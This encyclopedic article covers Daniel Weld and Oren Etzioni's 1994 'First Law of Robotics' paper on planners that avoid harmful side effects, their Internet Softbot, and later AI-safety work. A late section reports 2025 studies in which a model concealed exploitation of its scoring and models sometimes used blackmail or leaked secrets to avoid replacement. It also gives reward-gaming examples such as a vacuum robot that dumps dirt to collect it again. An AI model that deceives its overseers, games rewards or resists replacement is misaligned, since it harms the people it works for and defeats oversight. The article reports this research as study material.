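# Daniel Weld and the 1994 "First Law of Robotics" paper on agents that avoid harm

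## Daniel Weld, automated planning and the first internet agents

Daniel Weld is a computer scientist who made his name in automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with programs that work out their own course of action. In the 1994 paper *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Oren Etzioni, a colleague at the University of Washington in Seattle, asked their whole field how people can stop such a program from doing damage while it carries out an order. An agent is any program or machine that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, and Weld and Etzioni (1994) warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe.

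The title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose story "Runaround" (1942) contains three laws for robots. The first says a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and the third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Weld and Etzioni were mainly interested in the ranking, which puts avoiding harm above obedience. They gave examples of agents that do exactly what they are ordered to do but cause harm. A construction robot ordered to fill a pothole does so, then abandons its steamroller on a busy highway, along with spilled oil and lumps of tar. A program ordered to free some disk space deletes files that nobody can replace.

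Weld took bachelor's degrees in computer science and biochemistry at Yale in 1982 and a doctorate at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988. He went straight to the University of Washington, where he taught until 2021 and is now professor emeritus. His earliest research was in qualitative reasoning, which predicts how a physical system will behave from rough descriptions ("the pressure is rising") when exact numbers are missing. According to AI2's staff biography, *Daniel S. Weld*, he also co-founded Netbot, which made an early shopping search engine; AdRelevance, which monitored internet advertising; and Nimble Technology, a data integration company. In the 2010s he worked extensively on crowdsourcing, where many people online each do a small piece of a job, and on information extraction, which turns ordinary text into database entries.

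In 2018 Weld joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up in 2014. Etzioni, its founding chief executive, left in 2022, according to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. In March 2025 Weld was chief scientist and general manager of Semantic Scholar, Ai2's database of scientific papers, according to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Generative AI and the Future of Research Speaker Series* (2025). That August, in a report on the launch of Asta, a set of AI agents for researchers, GeekWire called him the chief scientist of Ai2 itself. He and Etzioni were still writing together in October 2026, when they published *The colorful and cranky language of the AI era* (Etzioni and Weld, 2026), which defined more than 35 current phrases, from "AI slop" to "P(doom)".

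### Classical planning

The 1994 paper builds on planning, which was already a standard way of choosing actions in AI. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current world, a goal, and a list of available actions, and produces a plan, a set of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. The description of the world at one moment is called a state, and is essentially a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

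Suppose a computer has a file called thesis.tex on its disk and an empty tape drive. The user's goal is to have thesis.tex on tape and no longer on the disk. The planner can use four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load a tape | The drive is empty | A tape is in the drive; the drive is no longer empty |
| Archive file *f* | *f* is on the disk; a tape is in the drive | *f* is on tape |
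| Delete file *f* | *f* is on the disk | *f* is no longer on the disk |
| Empty folder *d* | None | For every file: if it is in *d*, it is no longer on the disk |

Many planners work backwards from the goal. Only the archive action puts a file on tape, so the planner adds "archive thesis.tex" to the plan. That action's preconditions become subgoals, conditions the plan must meet first. One is already met because the file is on the disk. The other requires a tape in the drive, so the planner adds "load a tape", whose precondition is true at the start. For the second half of the goal, it adds "delete thesis.tex". Working backwards keeps the search smaller than trying every possible action, because the planner considers only actions that achieve a remaining goal or subgoal.

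The last row of the table shows a conditional effect, which occurs only if another condition is true when the action runs. Emptying a folder removes thesis.tex only if the file is in that folder. Conditional effects matter for safety because the same command can be harmless in one state and destructive in another.

Classical planning makes a set of simplifying assumptions, which Weld and Etzioni adopted for their safety work. The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, and nothing changes except through its own actions. Each action is indivisible and has fully predictable effects. In the tape example, this means that no other user is saving files at the same time and no tape ever jams. These are strong assumptions for a real computer, and even stronger for a highway, but they allow a planner to prove that its plan will work before running any commands.

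### How a planner detects a threat

The tape plan contains the right three actions, but nothing yet prevents the deletion from running first, which would leave no file to archive. A planner has to detect this problem, and Weld and Etzioni later adapted the method for detecting it so that agents could avoid harm.

Penberthy and Weld described one such planner, UCPOP, in 1992. It is a partial-order planner, which means it adds an ordering constraint ("this before that") between steps only when one is needed. It also records why each step is there, using causal links. A causal link from step A to step B, labelled with a fact *q*, means that A makes *q* true and B depends on *q*. A third step C threatens the link if C could make *q* false and the ordering constraints still allow C to run between A and B.

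UCPOP represents the initial state as a dummy first step, whose effects are all the facts true at the start, and the goal as a dummy last step, whose preconditions are what the user wants. The planner can then treat initial facts, intermediate results and final goals in the same way. In the tape example, a causal link labelled "thesis.tex is on the disk" runs from the start to "archive thesis.tex". "Delete thesis.tex" threatens this link because it makes that fact false and could still run before the archiving. The planner can try to move the threatening step before the link (demotion) or after it (promotion). Nothing can come before the start, so only promotion is possible here. The finished plan loads the tape, archives the file and then deletes it.

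Reordering does not always help. Penberthy and Weld work through a puzzle in which a briefcase, a paycheck and a dictionary are all at home, with the paycheck inside the briefcase. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck still at home. UCPOP first adds the step of moving the briefcase to the office. Moving the briefcase also moves its contents, so the same step can deliver the dictionary if it is inside, and UCPOP makes that a subgoal. The paycheck is already at home and seems to need no action, so UCPOP draws a causal link straight from the start to the goal.

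The move threatens that link because it would take the paycheck to the office too. Reordering the steps can't remove the threat, since the move has to happen between the start and the goal. But the paycheck travels only if it is in the briefcase, so UCPOP adds a subgoal that the paycheck *not* be in the briefcase, and meets it by adding a step that takes the paycheck out. In later work, Weld calls this repair "confrontation". On an IBM workstation of the time, UCPOP solved the version of the puzzle with "for every object" effects in 670 milliseconds, after considering 11 partial plans.

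Penberthy and Weld also proved that UCPOP is sound, meaning that any plan it returns reaches the goal, and complete, meaning that a suitable search strategy will find a plan if one exists. The completeness proof showed that the planning researcher Drew McDermott had been too pessimistic in 1991, when he wrote that anyone who wanted a completeness theorem had better build a planner that arranges its steps in one fixed sequence. UCPOP still takes exponential time in the worst case, so the work can multiply with each step a plan needs.

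Soundness has a more serious limit when the concern is harm. It guarantees only that the goal will be true at the end. Threat detection has the same limit, because it protects a fact only if some step or the goal depends on it. The paycheck stayed at home because the user had asked for that. If the goal had mentioned only the dictionary, the planner would have had no link to protect, and a plan that took the paycheck to the office would have counted as correct.

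### The Internet Softbot

In the fall of 1991 Etzioni started a project at Washington to build softbots (software robots), programs that pursue a user's goal by issuing commands on a computer or over the internet. The first softbot worked inside the Unix operating system, and the Internet Softbot followed. Etzioni and Weld (1994) describe the Internet Softbot in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* as a fully implemented agent. It could transfer files between machines with ftp, log in to remote computers with telnet, send mail and run many file-handling commands. It looked up information with the search services of the day, such as archie, gopher and netfind.

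The user said what they wanted, and the softbot had to work out how and when to do it. For example, a user might ask it to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). The user filled in a form, which the softbot translated into a logical statement that every memo with the subject "budget" and without the word "draft" should reach the person called Mitchell. This still left much unspecified, because there might be several Mitchells at CMU, the memos might be confidential, or Mitchell might be out of town.

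Even if the softbot's records contained only one Mitchell at CMU, it could not assume they were complete, because it was dealing with the whole internet. It therefore ran a command that lists every Mitchell at the university and, if there were several, asked the user to choose. If the user left out the university, the softbot could in principle search the entire internet for Mitchells, so it first estimated how much work a search would take. If the estimate was high, it asked the user for a workplace, a city or a field of interest. It then had to find an e-mail address and pick a suitable file format.

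The softbot used planning to combine internet services. Each service was described by its preconditions and effects, much like the rows of the table above. Netfind, for example, could look up a person's e-mail address, but only given the city or institution where that person worked. If the softbot needed the address of the researcher David McAllester and did not know his institution, finding it became a subgoal. It could search bibliographic databases for one of McAllester's technical reports, read the institution off the report and pass it to netfind. No programmer had written that sequence in advance. Etzioni and Weld wrote that "a softbot is worth a thousand shell scripts". If a service was down, the softbot backtracked and tried another route, which an ordinary script with fixed steps could not do.

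The same flexibility made harm a practical concern. A programmer can read a script's commands before anyone runs it, but a softbot's user sees only the request. The planner assembles the commands afterwards, in combinations that its builders may never have considered. Etzioni and Weld thought the greatest danger came from this ability to plan. Their example is the task "Reduce disk utilization below 90%," which many plans achieve. The softbot could copy old files to tape and then delete them, or it could simply delete them. Both plans are sound, but the second is shorter, and the deleted files might include the only copy of someone's paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system that scientists use. Since the goal does not mention the paper, an ordinary planner has no causal link that the deletion could threaten.

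Asking users to word their requests more carefully could have solved the problem only by giving up much of the softbot's purpose. Etzioni and Weld wanted it to be "charitable", meaning that it should treat a request as a clue to what the person wants and fill in the rest. A user who asks for more disk space doesn't think to list every file that should be kept. They add in a footnote to their article that the best response to an unethical or dangerous request may be to alter or refuse it.

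Weld and Etzioni compared the softbot to a table saw, a powerful tool that can cut through a tendon, and pointed out that ordinary software already had a few guards. The Macintosh, for example, refused to reformat its startup disk. A guard of that kind covers one command that a programmer has foreseen, but a softbot needed protection that would apply to any plan for any goal. Their answer was to give the planner a list of conditions to protect whether or not the goal mentions them, some at every step (dont-disturb) and others only by the end of the plan (restore), and to extend threat detection so that it checks each new action against that list. When the article on the softbot appeared in July 1994, the softbot was at work on the internet, but Etzioni and Weld acknowledged that its safety rules were preliminary and "as yet unimplemented".

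## The 1994 paper and its two kinds of constraint

Weld and Etzioni published *The First Law of Robotics* as a six-page paper at the 1994 AAAI conference, one of the main annual meetings of AI researchers. They ask four questions. How should one formalize the everyday notion of harm? How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impossible amount of computing? What should it do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm? When should it stop a person from harming herself? They work out answers to the first three for agents that use classical planning, and sketch an answer to the fourth.

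The paper opens with two scenarios that call for different constraints. A softbot cleaning a disk should never delete irreplaceable files, so the files need the strict protection of dont-disturb. A construction robot can hardly fill a pothole without bringing a steamroller and tar onto the road, and it fails only if it leaves them there, so restore is enough for the road.

Weld and Etzioni did not claim that this was the right way to formalize Asimov's law. They saw their main contribution as the "call to arms" in the title, a demand that researchers find a credible safeguard before anyone releases autonomous agents into the real world. They predicted that society would otherwise reject such agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that this prediction was wrong, but the four questions do not depend on it.

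### Why they chose constraints

An agent could judge harm with a utility function, which ranks states of the world from worse to better. It could then weigh a lost file against a full disk. But this can require much more search, because an ordinary planner stops at the first plan that works, while one that must find the best plan may have to examine all of them.

Weld and Etzioni also considered temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. Before each action, the agent would have to prove that the action does no harm. They found this approach elegant but again too computationally demanding, and existing planners that accepted goals about time were too slow for their needs.

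Other researchers at the time built reactive agents, which respond directly to their surroundings without planning ahead. A designer could try to engineer safe responses by hand, but would have to do it again for every goal the agent might receive. The designer would also have to rebuild the agent for each user with a different idea of harm.

Weld and Etzioni settled for an agent that accepts any plan that reaches the goal without breaking a constraint. Constraints can express less than a utility function, since a plan either meets a constraint or doesn't, but they fit into standard planning algorithms with few changes. A user can also state a constraint once and have it apply to every later request.

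The paper keeps the assumptions of classical planning and adds that each action's description must list every fact the action changes, because the planner has no general rules for working out further consequences. If a description omits an effect, no safety check based on that description can catch that effect.

### The strict constraint: dont-disturb

A dont-disturb constraint contains a single logical sentence, here written *C*. The paper's main example protects files that have no backup:

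dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and *f* stands for any object, so anything that is on tape or exists as a file when the agent starts must continue to meet at least one of those conditions. The agent may delete a file that has a copy on tape, but not one that exists only on the disk.

For the formal definition, let *W*₀ be a description of the initial state and *W*ⱼ a description of the state after the plan's *j*-th action. Let θ be any way of replacing the variables in *C* with particular objects, such as *f* with paper.tex. A plan of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every θ and every *j* from 1 to *n*:

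if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right. So if *C* was true of an object at the start, it must be true of that object after every action. If a plan leaves the order of some steps open, every order it permits must meet this condition.

The "if" clause means that only new violations count. Suppose *C* requires all of Gore's files to be protected from other readers, but one is already readable when the agent starts. The agent must not expose any more of Gore's files, but it doesn't have to fix the one that was already readable. In the tape example, the clause also lets the softbot delete scratch files it creates, because they did not exist at the start and were not on tape.

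Counting only new violations also prevents the constraints from contradicting one another. Earlier researchers had used constraints that require a condition to be true over a period of time. Two of those can conflict, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given set does. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. Weld and Etzioni's extreme example is dont-disturb(*P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". No state can satisfy that sentence, but they accept it as a constraint and read it as an order to leave every instance of *P* as it is. That reading works if each half of the sentence is treated as a separate condition.

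These constraints rank above the user's orders. If the softbot can free disk space only by deleting valuable files that have no backup, it should refuse the request. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "safe" if it guarantees to obey all its dont-disturb constraints, so the word covers only the harms that someone has written down.

### How the planner tests an action

Before the planner adds an action, it checks each effect *E* of that action against each constraint *C*. It computes violation(*E*, *C*), the condition under which the effect would break the constraint.

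If the constraint is dont-disturb(*P* ∨ *Q*) and the effect makes *P* false, the answer is ¬*Q*, because the constraint breaks only if *Q* is also false. An answer of "false" means the effect can never break the constraint, and "true" means it always does.

For each constraint, the test takes O(*ec*) time, where *e* is the number of basic facts in the action's effects and *c* is the number of basic statements in the constraint once it is in a standard form. The work therefore grows no faster than *e* times *c*. Deleting one file changes one fact, and the tape constraint contains two statements, so this check takes very little work.

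If the test returns anything other than "false", the planner must choose one of four responses. In the table, *R* is the condition that the test returned.

| Response | When it is available | What the planner does | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | *E* was already true at the start | Adds the action as it stands | Proportional to the size of the initial state |
| Confront | The effect occurs only if some condition *S* holds | Adds a subgoal that *S* be false before the action | Proportional to the size of *S* |
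| Evade | Other steps can ensure that *R* is false afterwards | Adds a subgoal that achieves this | The time needed to work *R* back through the action |
| Refuse | Always | Rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the subgoal | Constant |

Weld and Etzioni apply the test to the disk-cleaning request, which requires disk use to fall below 90%. The planner considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes the file. The command's effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and the test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), meaning that deletion will break the constraint if the paper is not on tape.

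The planner can't disavow the effect, because paper.tex does exist at the start. Nor can it confront the effect, because "rm" deletes the file unconditionally. (If the command were to empty a folder, the planner could confront the effect by having the file moved out first.)

That leaves two responses. The planner can evade by ensuring that paper.tex is on tape after the deletion. Deleting the file from the disk does not affect the tape, so the planner adds a step to archive the file first. If it cannot do so, perhaps because there is no tape, it must refuse the deletion and look for space elsewhere. If every other route also breaks a constraint, the user's request goes unfulfilled.

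As worded in the paper, the disavow rule allows a violation of dont-disturb in this same example. Suppose that after the deletion another step wipes the tape for reuse. Wiping has the effect that paper.tex is not on tape, which was already true at the start, so the planner may disavow that effect. The file is then gone from both places, which the definition of dont-disturb forbids. A stricter rule would prevent this by letting the planner disavow an effect only if the whole constraint was already broken for that file at the start.

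Planning can be slow even when the test is quick. Refusing an action leaves fewer options to explore, which can speed up the search, but it may also force the planner to look much further for a safe plan, or to search forever. A smaller drawback is that the test can be overcautious when an action still contains blanks, such as "delete some file" before the planner has picked one. The planner can then miss a safe plan. Weld and Etzioni accepted this because they believed an exact test would take exponential time in the worst case.

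### The weaker constraint: restore

A ban that holds at every step would make many ordinary tasks impossible. To search old mail, a softbot may have to uncompress the files that contain it, which does no harm if the softbot compresses them again afterwards. The constraint restore(compressed(*f*)) requires only that it recompress them. Weld and Etzioni also mention hanging up phones, closing drawers and returning utensils to their place. They call an agent that respects all its restore constraints "tidy".

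With *G* for the user's goal and *W*ₙ for the state after the last action, a plan satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every θ:

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ

Under restore, if *C* held of an object at the start, it must hold again at the end unless the user's goal requires it to be false. For example, a user who asks for an uncompressed copy of a file gets one. The full ranking therefore puts dont-disturb above the user's goal and the goal above restore. As before, the agent is responsible only for its own changes and does not have to clean up a mess that was already there.

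The planner handles tidiness in two phases. Suppose the user wants to print a compressed report. In the first phase the planner ignores tidiness and finds a safe plan, which is to uncompress the report and then print it. In the second phase it checks the effects of each step against the restore constraints. Uncompressing the report conflicts with restore(compressed(*f*)), and the report was compressed at the start, so the planner adds the goal of compressing it again. The final plan is to uncompress the report, print it, and compress it again. If a step had uncompressed every file in a folder, the planner would have added a goal for each file that was compressed at the start.

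Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when someone wipes a countertop and knocks crumbs onto a clean floor. The planner therefore tests each clean-up step too, and can plan to sweep the floor afterwards or catch the crumbs as they fall. If it runs out of ways to achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and moves on to the next. It does not drop the user's order, even if the agent leaves something out of place.

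This method can miss a tidy plan that exists. Suppose either of two commands would safely reach the user's goal, and in the first phase the planner picks the one that leaves a permanent mess. The second phase then fails, although the other command would have made no mess. The planner could go back and change its first choice, but it might end up searching every possible way to reach the goal. Weld and Etzioni rejected utility functions because they would require this kind of exhaustive search.

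Weld and Etzioni report that the problem did not arise in the cases they examined. They attribute this to most actions in software and in kitchens being reversible, and they conjecture that a planner can usually achieve clean-up goals in any order without undoing earlier ones. When both conditions hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. The second condition remains a conjecture, however, and the first may not hold in other settings, such as when an agent spills oil on a highway.

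The restore constraint also requires someone to choose in advance which facts matter. In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) instead have the planner count all the facts that differ between start and finish and weigh that count against the cost of the plan.

### Vigilance and thrift

In their July 1994 magazine article, Etzioni and Weld wrote that a softbot should be safe, tidy, thrifty with valuable resources, and vigilant, meaning that it should block human actions that have unintended consequences. The formal paper fully defines only safety and tidiness.

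Vigilance corresponds to the "through inaction" half of Asimov's first law. Computers already had a crude form of it in the prompts that make users confirm before deleting all their files. Weld and Etzioni suggest extending both constraints by adding the name of the agent whose actions they cover. With "self", the constraints work as before. With "Sam", the agent would clean up after Sam and try to prevent Sam's safety violations, and with "everyone" it would do the same for all other agents.

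Weld and Etzioni saw three problems with vigilance. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might compress a file that Sam has just uncompressed to read, and it has no good way to tell when Sam has finished. They also expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying. Finally, an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking whether something dangerous was about to happen.

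A duty to prevent harm can also be impossible for an agent to fulfill. The consultant Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, describes a robot that sees two people in equal danger and can protect only one. The dont-disturb constraint avoids that deadlock because an agent can always satisfy it by doing nothing, but that agent would also let both people come to harm.

Limiting the use of resources raises a different difficulty, because some goals legitimately use them up. Weld and Etzioni ask, for example, how many eggs an agent should break to make an omelet. They propose a "min-consume" constraint, which would require the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. But to find the plan that uses the least, the agent might again have to examine every plan that reaches the goal. They leave this problem open and hope to learn from existing research on planning with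 limited resources.

### Objections and the authors' own doubts

Weld and Etzioni support their proposal with definitions, worked examples and an analysis of how much computation the constraints require. They report no measured experiments, so the paper contains no running times and no count of how often the constraints prevented damage. They credit earlier work on goal conflict as a forerunner of dont-disturb and work on "clean up plans" as a forerunner of restore. They describe their own advances as precise definitions, a way to build both constraints into standard planners, and the analysis of computation.

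The assumptions of classical planning are a serious limitation, and did not hold even for Weld and Etzioni's own Internet Softbot. If a colleague saves a new file while the softbot is working, the definition of dont-disturb does not protect that file, because it did not exist at the start. They said their most important open question was how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) built safety constraints into a kind of planning that allows for uncertain outcomes.

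Someone also has to write the constraints. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) cite the 1994 paper as an example of listing safety constraints explicitly, which they consider "labor-intensive and brittle" and unlikely to scale. That criticism is strongest where the possible harms are varied. A single tape constraint covers every file and request, but it doesn't protect a vase in a robot's path. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) note that people may not think of the vase when they set the goal. The planner's model may also have no term for vases, so nobody could write the constraint directly. Weld and Etzioni themselves asked whether constraints like theirs are the "right" way to represent harm to an agent.

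Even a well-chosen constraint can be too rigid, because dont-disturb treats a trivial breach the same as a disaster. Suppose a server is about to crash for lack of disk space, no tape is available, and the softbot could prevent the crash by deleting one worthless file. The tape constraint forbids the deletion. The ranking has no setting between dont-disturb and restore, so if the user switched to restore, the goal would take priority even when the file was irreplaceable.

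Clarke had argued a few months earlier that a useful robot needs this kind of judgment, because in many of Asimov's stories any action carries some risk to a person. In one of them, a robot snatches a child out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. An absolute ban on hurting the child would have ruled out the rescue. Weld and Etzioni knew they had given up such trade-offs in return for faster planning, and they ended the paper by asking whether an agent could handle them without the computationally demanding methods of decision theory.

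## Side effects, the 2015 grant and Weld's views on AI risk

A year after the 1994 paper, Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, predicted that busy or inexperienced users would refuse to deal with the internet directly and would hand their tasks to agents that could work without supervision. The last of the five pressing research problems the article lists is "softbot safety systems". Etzioni and Weld wrote that a powerful agent would be "more dangerous than desirable" without a guarantee that it would respect its owner's goals and interests.

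By then the softbot had a new planner, XII, which extended UCPOP to handle incomplete information by alternating between planning and acting. If a user asked for all of a researcher's technical reports that were not already stored locally, the softbot found the researcher's machine and checked its files and the local disk before planning the downloads. An agent that discovers a file partway through its work may be unable to determine whether the file had a backup when the work began, so it can't always apply the 1994 tape constraint.

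### A reply from Southern California

David Pynadath and Milind Tambe, of the University of Southern California, took up the challenge in a 2001 paper subtitled "A Response to the Call to Arms". They had seen agents cause trouble in Electric Elves, a project in which their research group gave its members software assistants that rescheduled meetings and found volunteers for presentations. An early version learned its rules from the users' past choices. One assistant canceled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples. Assistants also postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, and volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give.

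The results of these assistants' actions were uncertain because they depended on whether a user was running late or would answer a question in time. Pynadath and Tambe therefore used a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action and assigns numerical rewards to the results. Standard algorithms then compute a policy, which specifies an action for every state so as to maximize reward on average.

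*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* adds four types of safety constraint, which forbid or require particular actions or states, and modifies the standard algorithms so that the agent's policy obeys them. Pynadath and Tambe proved the new algorithm correct and tested it in a real deployment. A user could, for example, forbid an assistant to cancel meetings with the director, and the constraint would outrank any reward the assistant expected from canceling, just as dont-disturb outranks an agent's goals. Unlike dont-disturb constraints, the constraints that require something can't be satisfied by doing nothing, and they can conflict, because one user may require an action that another forbids.

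Weld later worked on planning under uncertainty. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012), Andrey Kolobov, Mausam and Weld studied how to plan when some states are dead ends, from which the agent can no longer reach its goal.

### The 2015 grant

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The accompanying article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), explains the interest in systems with strong guarantees by quoting Weld and Etzioni's prediction from the 1994 paper that society would reject unsafe agents.

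They also distinguish verification, which is whether an agent meets its formal requirements, from validity, which is whether meeting them leads to behavior that people want. A vacuum robot required to collect as much dirt as possible can do so by dumping its dirt and collecting it again. The 1994 method addresses verification but not validity.

The letter persuaded Elon Musk to give $10 million for research. The Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It recommended $200,000 for Weld.

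The aims of Weld's project, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning* (2023), are close to those of the 1994 paper. Planning algorithms don't understand harm and can't tell good side effects from bad ones, so the project was to develop representations and algorithms that would let them do so. This time the agents would plan with probabilities or use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. The constraints would be "social norms that we can trust the agent will not knowingly violate". The 1994 definitions did not need the word "knowingly", because in classical planning the effects of every action are known in advance.

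Weld also wanted agents to get a person's approval before carrying out an unusual plan. In *AI Researcher Daniel Weld*, a profile for the institute, Kumar (2016) reports how this might work. An agent that has seen people take actions 1 to 3 can treat them as normal. If it finds a clever plan that includes the rarely used action 5, Weld said, "maybe it should run that one by a live human being." Over time the agent would learn which actions need confirmation.

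This idea is attractive because nobody has to describe the harm in advance. But an agent that checks only unusual plans can miss harm from common actions. People delete files every day, so an agent that cleaned a disk by deleting the only copy of a paper might never ask first. An agent that often found new but harmless plans would also interrupt its user constantly, the annoyance Weld and Etzioni had expected from vigilance.

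For results, Kumar's profile lists one publication, a newspaper-style opinion essay, but no planning algorithm. The profile appeared in October 2016, about a year into a program that could fund teams for up to three years, so it is not a full account of what the money paid for. Most of it concerns machine learning systems that explain their decisions, a topic that was becoming the center of Weld's research.

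### Weld's public statements, 2015 to 2017

In April 2015 Weld and his colleague Pedro Domingos told their university's student newspaper that people greatly exaggerated the danger of machines taking over the world. Their department, UW CSE, reported in *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* that they considered other worries valid, including that robots might replace people in some jobs and that computers might misinterpret their instructions. They thought AI with general intelligence would need safeguards but was a long way off.

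Kumar lists *The real threat of artificial intelligence*, an essay Weld wrote for GeekWire in May 2016. In it, Weld called it far-fetched that AI would turn on humanity of its own accord, but he put the chance that a terrorist would try to direct an AI system to do so at nearly 100 percent. He saw better cybersecurity as the defense in either case. He considered unemployment a greater threat than either. Six percent of American jobs were in trucking and transportation, and he expected drivers to be obsolete in 15 years, or by about 2031.

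Weld also gave examples of serious damage caused by programs that were not intelligent. In August 2012 a new trading system at the firm Knight Capital made 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. In 2003 an error in power-monitoring software led to a blackout that affected 50 million people.

In January 2017 Weld attended a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced a list of principles for AI research and policy. He signed the list, but afterwards told the Future of Life Institute that he had been "a little bit torn". In the institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he objected to the wording of many principles and to the lack of priorities among them. He said many would apply equally to biotechnology or pesticides, so a list about AI wrongly implied that AI was the greater concern. He hoped there would be no arms race in autonomous weapons, but he could not see what the principle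 against one would require anyone to do, since each side could blame the other.

The principle on catastrophic and existential risks made Weld uneasy because it implied that AI had a significant chance of threatening human existence. He supported some people working on that question, but he was more concerned about catastrophes from narrow systems deployed foolishly. He thought the immediate risk depended less on a system's intelligence than on the power of its effectors (the means by which it acts) and the constraints on its behavior. Knight Capital's trading program was much less intelligent than AlphaGo, which had beaten the world's best Go players, but AlphaGo could not hurt anyone. He added that specifying constraints is "extremely hard".

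The Knight Capital case is good evidence that a system can do great harm without much intelligence, but weaker evidence that intelligence adds little to the danger. Etzioni and Weld themselves considered the softbot's ability to plan its greatest danger. An agent with general access to a computer may therefore become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, even if its effectors stay the same.

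The 2016 essay's claim that "computers have no hidden goals or secret motivations; they loyally follow their programmers" has held up poorly. A programmer writes a trading system's rules, but a language model acquires much of its behavior in training, and its developers can't simply inspect the model to learn its goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of investigators were not told the objective, and three of them found it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated companies. Models from every developer they tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to reach their goals or avoid replacement.

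The two experiments show that a computer can have a hidden objective and can act against the people it works for. Neither shows a deployed system plotting against people, because researchers deliberately created the hidden objective in one and the pressure in the other. Weld's dismissal of autonomous AI as a threat depends partly on the sentence, but his prediction about terrorists and his warning about jobs do not.

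### Side effects in reinforcement learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) raised for machine learning the problem that Weld and Etzioni had posed for planners. It describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way because that is quicker. A designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but may not be able to think of everything else the robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty on change in general.

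The simplest penalty measures how far the present state is from the initial one, much like a restore constraint on every fact. Amodei and colleagues call this "very naive" because the agent would also resist changes that people make. If someone opened a window, the robot might close it. Weld and Etzioni had avoided this problem by assuming a static world.

A better comparison is with the state that would have resulted if the agent had stayed passive. But passivity can be hard to define, because a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely stop. Amodei and colleagues also consider penalizing an agent for having the power to cause side effects, so that a cleaning robot would avoid taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. A dont-disturb constraint on the electronics would allow the bucket as long as the plan spilled nothing. A crude penalty on power might also perversely lead the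 robot to smash a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

Amodei and colleagues cite the 1994 paper in a short list of earlier calls for safety research, but they don't present it as a source for any of these methods.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the general form of such a penalty, which in slightly simplified notation is:

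R(*s*ₜ) = R_spec(*s*ₜ) − λ · *d*(*s*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*, R_spec is the reward the designer specified, and *b*ₜ is the baseline, the state used for comparison. The function *d* measures the agent's impact, and the number λ sets how heavily that impact counts.

One way to define *d* is relative reachability, which Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, introduced to a general audience. Krakovna thinks of a side effect as a disruption that the agent did not need to cause in order to achieve its objective. The measure counts what the agent can no longer bring about:

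*d*(*s*ₜ, *b*ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(0, ρ(*b*ₜ, *s*) − ρ(*s*ₜ, *s*))

The sum runs over every state *s* in the set *S* of possible states, and |*S*| is the number of those states. The function ρ(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Only losses count, because the "max" turns any gain into zero.

Suppose the robot can be on the left or right of a room and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes four states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all four. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only two, so *d* is 2/4, or 0.5. If the task is worth 1, λ is 1 and the penalty applies once, breaking the vase leaves a score of 0.5. If the time lost by walking around the vase lowers the score by 0.2, the robot scores 0.8 and takes the detour. If the detour lowers the score by 0.6, the robot would score only 0.4 that way,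 so it breaks the vase. Raising λ to 2 reverses that choice, because breaking the vase then scores 0.

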